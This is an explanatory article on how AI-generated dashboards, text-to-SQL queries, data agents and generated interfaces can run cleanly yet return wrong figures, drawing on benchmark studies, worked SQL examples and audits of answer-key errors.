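# AI-generated dashboards, reports and business tools: undetected errors, checks and accountability

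## What AI-generated dashboards, reports and tools are

AI-generated dashboards, reports and business tools are charts, figures, documents and small programs that a language model produces from a request in ordinary language. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Recent models write computer code as well as prose, so a manager can ask how sales went in the north last quarter, and the model will write code that fetches the records, adds them up and draws the chart. Staff then use the result much as they would use a figure from a colleague, to order stock or chase a late payment, but the code can run without failing and still calculate the wrong thing.

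Organisations keep many of their working records in databases, which consist of tables, such as one for customers and another for orders. The schema is the list of those tables and their columns and how they connect. A query is a set of instructions, usually in the language SQL, that selects and combines records. In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a query. A data agent does more, working in several steps to find data, write and run code on it, and report the result. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data agents by interaction, meaning that the next action can depend on what the last one returned, so a system that writes a single query and stops does not count.

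### Four kinds of output

The simplest kind is an answer computed from a database. OpenAI built a data agent for its own staff, which ran on GPT-5.2 when Xu, Suresh and Tang described it in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (January 2026). In one of their screenshots, an employee asks how ChatGPT's weekly users on 6 October 2025 compare with the figure at the company's 2023 developer conference, and the agent reports about 800 million against about 100 million. VentureBeat, which interviewed Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data infrastructure, reported that a finance analyst who once needed hours to compare revenue across regions and customer groups now types the question into Slack and gets a chart in minutes.

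A generated interface is a screen with charts, controls or forms that a model has written or assembled for a request. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who wonders what happens to fourth-quarter profit if marketing spend rises by 15% in the United States and falls by 10% in Europe. A useful reply is a set of sliders and a chart that updates as the analyst moves them. Because each adjustment produces new figures, one wrong formula can cause errors in every scenario the analyst tries.

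People who do not program can now also make whole applications. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) is about a primary-school teacher in Bucharest who wanted to manage class trips. She wrote a description in Romanian, and her co-author, a computer scientist, added a few technical sentences. Google AI Studio, a browser tool that runs Google's Gemini models, turned the description into a working application in about seven minutes. The description was mostly application logic, the rules and calculations behind a screen, such as who qualifies, what is summed and what happens when data are missing. For example, a child had to be at least six at enrolment, and a pupil counted as a debtor if the family had not paid at least one day before the trip.

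Programmers call this way of working vibe coding, which Basgen and Frain (2026) define in *Vibe Coding in Production* as "running code you have not read". They do this themselves at Emerson College, which has seven such applications in production, all generated by Anthropic's Claude. One is a facilities system whose dashboards show each building's utility use, corrected for the weather. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, a third of whom had no programming training. Of that third, 27.8% used vibe coding for work and 31.5% for data analysis or charts. Everyone in the sample already vibe coded, so the survey cannot show how common the practice is among office staff in general.

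Written reports are the remaining kind. OpenAI's employees repeated some analyses so often that the company turned them into reusable instructions, including one set that produces weekly business reports. A report contains written claims as well as figures, often about causes. When a user asked why the use of one feature had dipped in December, OpenAI's agent replied that a logging fault since 13 November had caused an undercount. That is a much bigger claim than a user count, and a reader needs different evidence to check it.

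### From request to decision

All four kinds go through the same five steps: interpreting the request, choosing data, computing, displaying and acting. Most possible errors occur before the reader sees any output.

A request to show how the business is growing doesn't specify a period or a measure, so the software has to choose both. OpenAI's agent asks a clarifying question when a request is vague. If the user doesn't reply, it uses a default period, which may be the last seven days or the last 30. Unless the system states which period it picked, the user sees a growth figure without knowing what it covers. For a seasonal business, the choice of period could determine whether the figure shows growth or decline.

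The agent then has to choose among tables. OpenAI has about 70,000 datasets, and Xu and colleagues quote an employee who spends "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ, since some include logged-out users and some do not. Tang told VentureBeat that the model tends to be overconfident at this step, presenting a table as the right one and starting the analysis. Even if a system displays the name of its chosen table, most readers cannot judge the choice because they do not know the alternatives.

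Computing is even harder to follow. Suppose a customer has two orders and has made three support calls. A query that joins orders to calls by customer produces six rows, with each order appearing three times, so the customer's revenue comes out at three times its true value. Xu and colleagues list such joins, along with misapplied filters and unhandled missing values, among the faults that "can silently invalidate results". They also show a query of more than 180 lines and say it is not easy to tell whether it joins the right tables. The school-trips application has a button that reveals the SQL behind each list, which Mancas and Mancas consider irrelevant to anyone who does not develop databases.

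The display is the step the user sees in full, and it has its own errors. In the school-trips application, the table of totals per trip was missing a heading, so the remaining headings were one column too far left and the figures appeared under the wrong names. A user who knew roughly what each trip cost would notice this at once.

People decide how to act on the figures these tools produce. For example, a teacher writes to parents, or a sales director gives up on a target. By the time they act, someone has often copied the figure into an email or a slide, probably without any notes the software attached to it.

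How much of this a user can follow depends on the software's design and on how much of the work it does alone. OpenAI's agent summarizes its assumptions and steps beside each answer, links to the underlying query results and lets users interrupt it while it works. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into six levels, from 0, where people do everything by hand, to 5. At level 1 the system suggests a query, and a person runs and verifies it. At level 2 it carries out procedures inside a sequence that people designed, and at level 3 it also arranges the sequence, under supervision. Levels 4 and 5 have no supervisor, and in February 2026 Luo and colleagues still treated them as a vision. They complain that vendors use "data agent" for all of these levels, which leaves it unclear who is accountable when something fails. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey about privacy,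 reports that as autonomy increases, the agent builds its own queries and picks its own sources without a person inspecting each action, and the user can observe a smaller share of the data.

### Loud failures and silent errors

A loud failure, such as a crash, an error message or a blank screen, can't be mistaken for a result. A silent error is a wrong result delivered with no sign of failure. Gathani and colleagues, who call loud failures "self-announcing", often found both kinds when they had GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write screens for what-if questions. In the silent cases, the controls responded and the numbers updated, and only someone reading the code could have found the mistake.

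The school-trips application had everyday errors. Its "Debtors" screen listed every pupil who had signed up for a trip, while the printed report of the same name listed only the debtors. A status column marked unpaid cases in red, so a careful teacher would probably notice, but a teacher who wrote to everyone on the list would send reminders to families who had paid. When the testers corrected a child's birth date, the age beside it did not change. The calendar control blocked birth dates before 2013, but users could type any date into the same field, including future dates. Google AI Studio's description of the application still listed the minimum age under "strict validation rules". The application took seven minutes to generate, and Mancas and Mancas needed more than 24 hours of testing to find these errors.

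Whether an error is noticed depends partly on who is looking. Misplaced headings are obvious to someone who knows the figures but much less obvious to a new employee. Both are likely to miss a wrong age for a child, because almost nobody recomputes it from the birth date.

Obvious errors are also easier to fix automatically. If OpenAI's agent detects a problem in an intermediate result, such as a bad join that returned no rows, it investigates and tries again. This helps only with visible errors, so those that reach a reader will tend to look plausible. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google project in which a model writes a complete web page for each request. On one set of requests, the paper reports output errors in 60% of pages with the small model Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 29% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3. The errors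 it discusses are technical faults such as broken JavaScript, so the 0% rate doesn't show that the pages' content was accurate.

When a failure produces an error message, somebody at least knows to look for a problem, but the message can mislead. Zhou and colleagues point out that it often reflects a late symptom and gives little clue to the earlier step that caused the failure.

### How much of the screen the model writes

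Generated interfaces differ in how much freedom the model has. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, reduces this in its documentation to the question of who authors the interface.

The model has the least freedom when it fills a fixed screen. CopilotKit's *Fixed Schema A2UI* gives the example of a flight or order card, where people design the layout once and the agent supplies only the data. The model has somewhat more freedom when it chooses and arranges approved components. In A2UI, Google's open format for this, the application keeps a catalogue of trusted parts such as cards, buttons and text fields, and the agent can request only those parts. Google's *Introducing A2UI* describes a landscaping business's customer who uploads a photograph and gets a form made for that job. The model has the most freedom when it writes the whole screen as code, as in the system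 that Leviathan and colleagues built. People preferred that system's pages to ordinary formatted chatbot answers in 82.8% of comparisons.

LangChain and Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* both compare these approaches on visual consistency and security, and the tighter forms do better on both. They don't ensure that the figures are right, since a bar chart from an approved catalogue will display a revenue total that is three times too high as neatly as a correct one. But the tighter forms do leave fewer places to look for an error. If people wrote the card, a wrong number on it must come from the data or calculation that fed it. When a model writes the whole screen, the calculation and the display can sit in the same generated code. *ABRA* (2026) adds that the meaning of each control is then fixed in that code, so changing it means generating the screen again.

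### Ordinary dashboards and spreadsheets

For an ordinary dashboard, an analyst writes the query once and decides what counts as a customer or a sale, and many people then look at the same chart every week. OpenAI's agent uses this work. Its team flags established dashboards and executive reports as a "source of truth", because analysts put serious effort into getting them right, and gives other past queries less weight. Some organisations also maintain approved definitions of measures such as customers and sales for a model to use.

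Dashboards can be wrong as well. Tang described an employee who noticed that two of them showed different growth for ChatGPT's paid Plus plan. The agent traced the gap to five factors in a few minutes, work that she thought would have taken a person hours or days. The employee could notice the gap only because two lasting dashboards covered the same thing. When a model computes a figure once for one person, there is usually no other figure to compare it with.

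Spreadsheets are a closer comparison, and they often contain errors. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) compiles seven audits of spreadsheets in real use, which found errors in 24% of 367 files. However, most of the older audits used methods unlikely to catch a majority of errors, and the most recent ones found errors in at least 86% of files. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), on spreadsheets under American financial-reporting law, puts the share at 94% across several audits, though two professional auditors suggested that only about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". It is therefore fair to compare generated tools with human-made tools that contain errors. Conventional software doesn't check what its users meant either. When three members of Gathani's research team tried six what-if questions in Excel, Tableau, Power BI and Salesforce's Einstein Discovery, none offered a systematic way to validate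 that the finished analysis matched the question.

AI changes who writes the formulas. Someone who builds a spreadsheet by hand has typed them and can usually explain a few. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), a study of publicly known spreadsheet disasters, predicts that AI will reduce typing slips and perhaps bring new tools for finding errors. It also predicts that people will produce more content faster, from formulas they never understood. A model that gets a formula wrong can repeat the mistake in every cell of a column, so no cell stands out as a single mistyped one would.

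## How a question in plain language becomes a wrong number

Suppose a manager asks for the average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The company has only three accounts: customer A has one invoice of 300, customer B has one invoice of 100, and account C is on a free trial and has paid nothing. The answer is 400 divided by 2, or 200. To calculate this, a model has to make choices that the manager's question mostly leaves open: which tables to use, how to join them, which records to filter out, which dates to cover, what to add up, what to divide by, and at what level to group.

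### The choices behind one average

A tool asked about active customers has to choose which table defines "active." The company might keep a status for each account in its customers table and also record log-ins in a contacts table, which lists the people at each customer. Either could define an active customer, and the two will sometimes give different answers. Real databases have many more tables to choose from. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) is a set of test questions built from three private data warehouses, whose databases average 101.5 tables and 869.4 columns.

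To join two tables, the model needs a column in each that refers to the same thing. One of Chen and colleagues' questions is about rooms in the Stata building. The table of rooms identifies buildings only by code, so the model has to match "Stata building" to the Ray and Maria Stata Center in another table and get its code, 32. To connect the rooms with the courses taught in them, it must then match the column FCLT_ROOM_KEY to the column MEET_PLACE, although the database doesn't declare any link between them.

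The filter for trial accounts depends on how the company marks them, which may be with a plan name, a zero price or an undocumented column. People get filters wrong too. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited the human-written queries that serve as correct answers in two public tests. In a database of Californian schools, one column separates schools from school districts. The people who prepared the test had labelled that column "unuseful" and left it out of their queries for five questions about schools.

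"Last quarter" could mean a quarter of the calendar year or of the company's financial year, and an invoice could be counted by the date it was issued or the date it was paid. A query can also miss most of the last day. In four of the answers that Jin and Zhu checked, the query converted the end date into a time, and the function returned midnight at the start of that day, so the query dropped almost everything from that day. In a 92-day quarter with steady sales, this would lower reported revenue by about 1%, which few readers would notice.

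In a figure for revenue per active customer, "revenue" may mean amounts invoiced or amounts received, with or without refunds deducted. The number of active customers depends on how much activity makes a customer active, and the user may never see that cut-off. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*. An article reports almost no correlation (−0.1259) between budget and rating for low-budget horror films but doesn't define "low-budget". To reproduce the figure, a model had to try different cut-offs until it reached $1 million. Other cut-offs give different correlations, each calculated correctly for its own definition.

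Grouping determines the unit being averaged, such as invoices or customers. If a company sends customer A one invoice for 300 and customer B one invoice for 100, the average is 200 both per invoice and per customer. If it instead bills customer A in three instalments of 100, the average per invoice is 100, while the average per customer is still 200.

### Two queries that run cleanly

Suppose the model decides that a customer is active if one of its contacts has logged in since the quarter began, and writes this query:

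```sql
SELECT SUM(i.amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)
FROM customers c
JOIN invoices i ON i.customer_id = c.id
JOIN contacts p ON p.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.plan <> 'trial'
  AND p.last_login >= '2026-07-01'
  AND i.issued >= '2026-07-01' AND i.issued < '2026-10-01'
```

Customer A has three contacts, all of whom have logged in, and B has one. The query pairs each invoice with each contact of the same customer, so A's invoice appears three times and the sum is 300 + 300 + 300 + 100, or 1,000. The DISTINCT keyword makes the query count each customer only once, so the count is 2 and the average comes out at 500. Someone who compared the query with the request would find every part of the request in it, including the trial exclusion and the right quarter. They would also find DISTINCT, which prevents customers from being counted twice but doesn't prevent their invoices from being added more than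 once.

Now suppose the model uses the status column and wants to keep active customers who bought nothing that quarter, which is a reasonable choice. It needs a left join, which keeps customers that have no matching invoice:

```sql
SELECT SUM(i.amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)
FROM customers c
LEFT JOIN invoices i ON i.customer_id = c.id
  AND i.issued >= '2026-07-01' AND i.issued < '2026-10-01'
WHERE c.status = 'active'
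```

The model left out the condition on trial accounts. C has the status "active" and no invoice, so it adds nothing to the total but raises the count to 3. An ordinary join would have excluded C because it has no invoice, and the result would have been the correct 200 even without the condition, at least until some trial account received an invoice.

| Query | Total revenue | Customers counted | Average |
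|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 2 | 200 |
| Joined to contacts | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| Trial account included | 400 | 3 | 133.33 |

Both wrong queries are valid SQL. Every table and column in them exists, the amounts are numbers, and the database returns a single figure in the form the manager expected. Anyone can see that 500 is wrong when there are only two paying customers, because an average can't be higher than the largest value in it, but nobody would notice with 4,000 customers. The 133.33 is even harder to catch, since it lies between the two invoice amounts and could easily be true.

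### Errors that raise no warning

A database checks whether it can run a query, but it can't check whether the query answers the user's question, because it doesn't have the question. In a pilot experiment reported in *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), only 3% of incorrect queries raised a warning when the researchers ran them.

In one study's main test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote database queries to answer 1,534 questions from BIRD, a widely used public test set. It got 55.87% right, which leaves about 677 wrong. Running the queries exposed 2.95% of the wrong ones, or about 20. A set of fixed rules that also compared each query's structure with the question and the database schema exposed 6.5%.

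BIRD's answer key has many errors, so some of the 677 were probably correct. Even if half were, the share that raised a warning would only rise to about 6%. GPT-4o is also far behind the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues attribute the low share to models having become good at writing valid SQL, so a stronger model should make fewer mistakes overall, but an even smaller share of them would probably raise a warning.

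According to *SafeQL* (2026), standard databases also raise no error when a query returns an empty result, though many text-to-SQL tests treat one as an error. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a country column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". A filter for "United States" is valid there but matches no rows. Depending on the chart's code, the user may then see a blank or a zero for the company's largest market.

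### 405 wrong results from one data agent

A data agent's extra steps create more places for errors but also more chances to notice them. Yan and colleagues audited the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own plan. They ran it on 1,054 tasks from three public collections. KramaBench supplied 104 tasks that require finding the right files in a large, mixed store, DA-Code supplied 500 that cover data science more broadly, and DABStep supplied 450 that use financial data.

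DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks. In 405 of these failures (69.8%), it made a silent error, delivering a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a failure. It delivered a result on all but 84 tasks, and 41.8% of those results were silent errors.

Yan and colleagues sorted the silent errors into five categories: selecting the wrong data or scope, transforming the data wrongly, miscalculating, getting the output itself wrong, and using invented or unsupported data. Scope or selection errors were the most common, at 17.6% of delivered results, followed by transformation errors, at 12.4%. In the revenue example, counting the trial account would be a selection error and the contacts join would be a transformation error, so perfect arithmetic would not prevent either.

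One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. An agent merged the lists without specifying how to match their entries, so the software paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other, producing 25 rows instead of five. Another agent lost a whole year of data in a join that kept only the records with a match in both tables. A missing year is easy to overlook in a total, because the total doesn't show which years it includes.

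Yan and colleagues had an interest in finding faults, since they built a rival system, RADAR. But the agent they audited, DS-STAR, had the lowest combined rate of silent errors and missing results among the six existing agents they tested, at 46.4%, compared with 83.0% for the worst. The audit also covered only runs that scored zero, so it would miss a wrong figure in an answer that earned partial credit.

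The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is not among the strongest models of December 2026. When Yan and colleagues repeated the KramaBench tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DS-STAR's score rose from 0.484 to 0.530, compared with 0.768 for human experts. Task difficulty made a much bigger difference. On DABStep, DS-STAR got 86.1% of the easy questions right and 22.8% of the hard ones. A user who tries out an agent on simple questions could therefore trust it far too much.

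### Scores on public tests

Most public tests of text-to-SQL measure execution accuracy. Testers run the model's query and a reference query on the same database and mark the model's query correct if the results match.

BIRD is the best-known older test, with 12,751 questions over 95 databases, many of which contain messy values. According to the test's official page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, data engineers and database students reach 92.96% accuracy. BIRD supplies outside knowledge as hints, for instance that a loan requires an account of type "OWNER". Chen and colleagues put GPT-4o's accuracy on BIRD at about 82%, and Google Cloud reported 76.13% on a track that restricts elaborate software around the model.

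Spider 2.0 is closer to corporate work. Its databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and a solution can exceed 100 lines of SQL. OpenAI's o1-preview solves 17.1% of the original tasks, according to the test's official page, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. Scores then rose quickly. By February 2026, the agent QUVI, running on Gemini 3 Pro, had reached 94.15% on the version hosted on the Snowflake database service, according to *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026). In a press release that March, the vendor Genloop (2026) announced 96.7%.

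Much of this progress came from the software around the model. On XLANG Lab's leaderboard, Claude 4 Sonnet scores 25.78% inside the lab's own basic agent, 38.39% inside an agent from Chat2DB and 61.43% inside one from Meituan. QUVI builds its queries from a semantic layer, a maintained set of approved definitions, and each database needs its own. A company that uses the same model without the same preparation shouldn't expect the same score.

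Accuracy is much lower on private company data. On BEAVER, the best agents that Chen and colleagues tested reached 10.8% with GPT-5.2. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) still cited this figure in November 2026. When Chen and colleagues gave the software the correct tables, join columns, column meanings, domain knowledge and breakdown into steps, accuracy rose to 30.1%, but most queries were still wrong. Some of the remaining errors involved advanced SQL functions, grouping and ordering.

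*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the revenue example, using 1,066 questions from real company work in areas such as finance, treasury and human resources. For 96% of them, the answer depends on an internal rule that isn't in the question or schema, such as how the company defines a measure or assigns products to departments. The best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 6.8% right from the question and schema alone, 15.9% when it also had the relevant company document, and 21.4% when it had the exact rule. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, but they had to answer in one turn, without running their query and revising it.

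| Test | Tables per database | Columns per database | Highest accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 6.8 | 72.5 | about 82% |
| Spider 2.0 | 52.6 | 803.6 | 96.7% |
| BEAVER | 101.5 | 869.4 | 10.8% |
| EntSQL | about 2 | about 99 | 15.9% |

The figures for BEAVER and EntSQL are from tests without extra hints. EntSQL is hard because it combines long queries with private rules. The size of company databases may partly explain the low scores on BEAVER, but it can't explain those on EntSQL, which has only 35 tables spread over 15 groups of databases.

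Liao and colleagues also had human experts answer a sample of 212 questions. The experts got 33.5% right without documents, 46.2% with them and 84.0% with the exact rule, compared with 6.1%, 14.6% and 20.3% for Claude Code. The experts' low score without documents suggests that much of the difficulty is missing information. Even a stronger model can't deduce a company's private definition of revenue. The gap between 84.0% and 20.3% is different, because the experts and Claude Code both had the rule. Newer models may already have closed part of that gap, given how quickly scores on Spider 2.0 rose.

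Vendors' results also vary with the test. Genloop reports scoring 68.15% on LiveSQLBench, another set of realistic database tasks, far below its result on Spider 2.0. It reports 49.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some LiveSQLBench tasks require changing the data. On the 180 that only read it, Genloop reports 162 correct answers, or 90%. That figure is more relevant to an office that only wants figures from its records, though scores that companies publish about their own products should be treated with caution.

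### Errors in the answer keys

All these percentages depend on the reference answers being right, and many reference answers are wrong. Jin and Zhu examined 498 questions from a smaller official selection of BIRD and found errors in 52.8%. They also examined all 121 questions with public reference queries in Spider 2.0's Snowflake version and found errors in 62.8%. An AI reviewer flagged suspect cases, and human SQL experts made the final decisions.

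The faults resemble those in the revenue example. In four Spider 2.0 answers, a join or similar operation multiplied the rows and nobody removed the duplicates. Three others lacked a filter that the question required; one of them, for example, should have counted only utility patents. Another had longitude and latitude swapped, so it returned the weather for the wrong place. People wrote and reviewed these reference queries for a public test, and presumably ran them, which suggests that such errors are hard to see.

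The 62.8% includes some items without a wrong number. Jin and Zhu also counted questions with several reasonable readings, and seven with an unstated requirement that the system remove quotation marks from its output.

*MCI-SQL* (2026) gives a lower estimate of BIRD's error rate. Its team spent 15 days checking the development set by hand and made corrections to 412 of the 1,534 questions, about 27%. Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 questions drawn at random from the same set. The difference probably reflects how strictly each team treated ambiguity, but both figures are high for a test whose makers had announced a cleaned version in September 2023.

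Jin and Zhu then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on their 100 questions before and after the corrections. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. One called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the system in second place fell to eleventh. In five of the cases where CHESS had lost marks unfairly, the human author had forgotten the DISTINCT keyword in a count, but CHESS had included it. A company that had picked its system from the original leaderboard might well have picked the wrong one.

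It's harder to say what this means for the recent scores above 90% on Spider 2.0, which all came after XLANG Lab updated its reference queries on 29 October 2025. Jin and Zhu audited an earlier version. If the old errors had remained, a system could only have scored 96.7% by reproducing many of them. So the update probably fixed much of the problem, or else some systems have adapted to the answer key's peculiarities. Such adaptation is possible even without intent to cheat, because XLANG Lab has released the expected results for every question so that developers can evaluate their own systems.

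### From a public score to a company's own data

A score above 90% on Spider 2.0 is evidence that a well-built agent can write long, correct queries over large databases, provided that someone has documented the databases. The 2024 results suggesting that models can't cope with complicated SQL are out of date.

The score doesn't show whether the agent will use the company's definition of an active customer. *GROUND* (2026) points out that tests such as Spider and BIRD don't separately check whether a query uses approved measures, the right level of reporting and the required filters. Those choices moved the answer from 200 to 500 or 133.33. Zhou and colleagues write that tables and spreadsheets represent only part of what the data mean, so a data agent can start from a wrong reading of them even if its model reasons well.

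An average can also hide large differences between departments. When Liao and colleagues supplied the exact rules, the systems they tested averaged 30.4% on human-resources questions and almost zero on finance. Most finance questions needed long queries, while most human-resources questions needed short ones. A company would therefore learn very little from a pilot in human resources about whether the same tool can report profit.

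The low scores don't transfer directly either. BEAVER's queries come from the logs and production reports of large organisations, and Chen and colleagues recombined parts of them to create many more. A small firm whose staff ask short questions about a few clearly named tables should do much better than 10.8%. No public test can show where between the low and high scores it would land, since that depends on its own tables, its definitions and how its staff ask questions.

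Even a very accurate tool can regularly give staff wrong numbers without warning. If a company's tool is right 95% of the time and staff ask it 200 questions a week, about ten answers a week will be wrong. If Hong and colleagues' 3% held for these errors, the database would raise a warning about one of them roughly every three weeks, and staff would see the rest as ordinary figures.

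## Generated interfaces and application logic that run but do the wrong thing

For a model, writing a whole screen involves many more choices than writing a single query, including what each slider changes, which limits the answer must meet, and what to show when data are missing. Most users never open the code that contains these choices.

### What-if tools that answer a different question

Gathani and colleagues measured how often models get such screens wrong when the request is a what-if question. They collected 405 such questions about five public datasets, on subjects such as bank customers who leave, email campaigns, and advertising and sales. For each of three models, they drew a sample of 150 questions with the same mix as the full set. The model received a question and the dataset's schema and had one attempt to write the controls, the chart, the live prediction and the code that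 learns to predict the outcome from past data.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). All three are well behind the strongest models of December 2026. Before the test, the researchers used separate practice questions to revise the instructions and prevent technical errors, such as badly connected controls.

To decide whether a tool answered its question, they split the meaning of each question into six components:

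- **Scope:** the part of the data to analyse, such as customers in Germany.
- **Outcome variable:** the figure of interest, such as sales.
- **Perturbation:** which inputs change, and by how much.
- **Constraints:** limits that the answer must respect, such as a maximum budget.
- **Objective:** whether to minimise the outcome, maximise it or reach a target.
- **Analysis type:** one of 11 kinds, such as finding the inputs that would reach a target.

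Two people wrote down these components for all 405 questions and at first disagreed on 179 (44.2%). They settled all but 19 of these by discussion and needed a third person for the rest. Many of the questions therefore have more than one sensible reading, and some of the models' errors may be readings that another careful person would accept.

An automated judge then compared each tool's code with the agreed components. A tool passed only if no applicable component was wrong. The judge agreed with human scorers 90% of the time on a set of 40 tools. Agreement was lowest on the objective, so the figures for that component are the least certain.

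| Model | Attempts with no working screen | Working screens out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 20.7% | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 124 |

Between 35.5% and 81.9% of the working screens had at least one wrong component, depending on the model. The counts in the table match those percentages only if the errors were in 44 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 124 working screens and 68 of GPT-4o's 83. GPT-4o would then have answered 15 of its 150 questions fully correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have answered 80. The two models were released 16 months apart, so this is a large improvement, and a current model would probably do better still. But about a third of the working screens from the best of the three models still had at least one wrong component.

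Objectives and constraints were among the weakest components for every model. The worst model got the objective wrong in 77.5% of the cases that had one, and the worst error rate for constraints was 58.2%, although only about a third of the questions had any. Gathani and colleagues attribute this to the fact that code can run without an objective or constraints. A program can't chart sales without a sales column, so the model has to specify the outcome variable, but it can leave out a spending limit and still produce a complete screen.

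One task was to maximise the likelihood of a response to a marketing campaign. Two of the three models wrote tools that maximised total spending instead, which could send the campaign to big spenders who never respond. Another task limited how far a recommended change could depart from a customer's existing profile, and two of the three models dropped the limit. Since models can make the same mistake, comparing one model's answer with another's wouldn't reliably expose it.

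The mistakes can be small. In another part of the study, models wrote a specification and ordinary software built the screen from it. One question was what would happen if a score rose *by* 0.5, but the screen set the score *to* 0.5. Another question was which five factors were most important, but a minus sign in the specification made the screen rank the five least important ones, in the same layout.

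### A sales target shown as out of reach

The study's most detailed example is about advertising. The question was how much two inputs, paid views and Google impressions, would have to increase for sales to pass $950,000. It covered only weeks in which Division B had fewer than 15,000 affiliate impressions, which are views of advertisements on partners' websites.

GPT-5 wrote a tool with a slider for each input, cards that summarised the scope and the starting point, and a heatmap of predicted sales. The highest prediction it could reach was $933,027, which was $16,973 (1.8%) short of the goal, and every summary card showed that the goal could not be met. Such a small shortfall looks believable, so a manager might well have dropped the goal.

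Gathani and colleagues then answered the same question with their own software, which builds the screen from a written specification. It found increases that took predicted sales to $1,253,612, about 32% above the target.

Both tools predict sales with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a week into a group using yes-or-no tests, such as whether paid views exceed a certain number, and returns the average sales of the past weeks in that group. The prediction therefore depends heavily on which past weeks the trees learned from.

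GPT-5's code applied the limit of 15,000 affiliate impressions when it calculated the starting values, so the scope card at the top of the screen was right. But it then trained the random forest on every week in Division B, including those with heavy affiliate traffic, so the predictions did not reflect the limit. A careful user who checked the scope card against the question would have found that they matched, so this check would not have revealed the error.

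The second fault was that the code searched a fixed grid of increases for the two inputs, which was far too coarse for the data. A search that tries increases of 0, 10,000 and 20,000 can't find a solution that exists only near 14,000. In this case, predicted sales barely moved across the whole grid, and the code treated the target as unachievable when the search had shown only that none of the combinations it tried would work. If the screen had shown how many combinations had been tried, the manager would at least have had a reason to ask for a wider search.

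The $1,253,612 is also an unverified prediction. It comes from another random forest, in software that the researchers built and had an interest in promoting. It reflects patterns in past weeks, which don't prove that buying more views would cause more sales. Still, the comparison shows that GPT-5's tool ruled out an outcome that is possible under the requested method.

Only the misplaced filter fits the six components, as an error of scope. A tool whose only fault was a coarse search grid could have passed the test, because none of the components covers that fault. The published error rates therefore probably miss some faulty tools.

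### What other studies count as an error

The 0% error rate that Leviathan and colleagues reported for Google's newer models covers only technical faults, so it doesn't conflict with a rate of 35.5% or more for wrong analyses. For the rest of their evaluation, they asked people which of two results they preferred. Raters saw pages for about 90 requests that users had typed into a public chatbot site, and two raters judged each pair. On a second set of requests, all seeking information, raters preferred the generated page to an ordinary chatbot answer 90.5% of the time. They preferred pages by human web developers to the generated ones in 50.0% of comparisons, and preferred the generated ones in 35.3%.

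The sample pages include an illustrated history of clocks, a memory game and an explanation of fractals with a "Dimension Calculator". A rater can tell whether the calculator looks good and responds to clicks. Few would work out a fractal's dimension by hand to check the formula, and that wasn't part of their task in the study.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026), an October study by researchers from the University of Hong Kong, Microsoft Research and other institutions, uses a much stricter measure. Its system, GenUI-Harness, handles requests such as changing a flight booking. One agent looks up the relevant records, a second writes a form for whatever the user still has to decide, and the first agent then carries out the action. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the expected state, so a booking in the wrong cabin counts as a failure even if the form looks perfect.

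The main test had 300 tasks across ten areas, including hotels, bank accounts and medical appointments. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, succeeded in 31.6% of attempts, compared with 25.2% for GPT-5.4 and 35.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had three attempts at every task. Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 46.7% of tasks, but a customer changing a flight wants the first attempt to work. A small model that the researchers trained for the job did slightly better than the other three, succeeding in 36.0% of attempts.

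The requests were difficult because the researchers deliberately removed details from them, so that the agent had to find those details in the records or ask for them. The size of the databases can't explain the low scores, since the ten together contain only 786 records. Having to generate forms doesn't explain them either, since agents that asked in plain text instead did somewhat worse on average.

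Across four of the models, 52.0% of failures came from an interface that the user couldn't operate successfully, and 44.5% from an action with the wrong values. Users will notice some failures of the first kind, such as a form that allows one choice when they need two. They can miss the second kind. In one case, the form had a cabin class that the user couldn't change, and it submitted the wrong class even though the request was clear.

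It's hard to know how many of these errors a person would have caught, because another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, played the user. A traveller might have spotted the wrong cabin before pressing the button. The study also checks only what the system saves, so a form that displayed the wrong total price but stored the right booking would count as a success.

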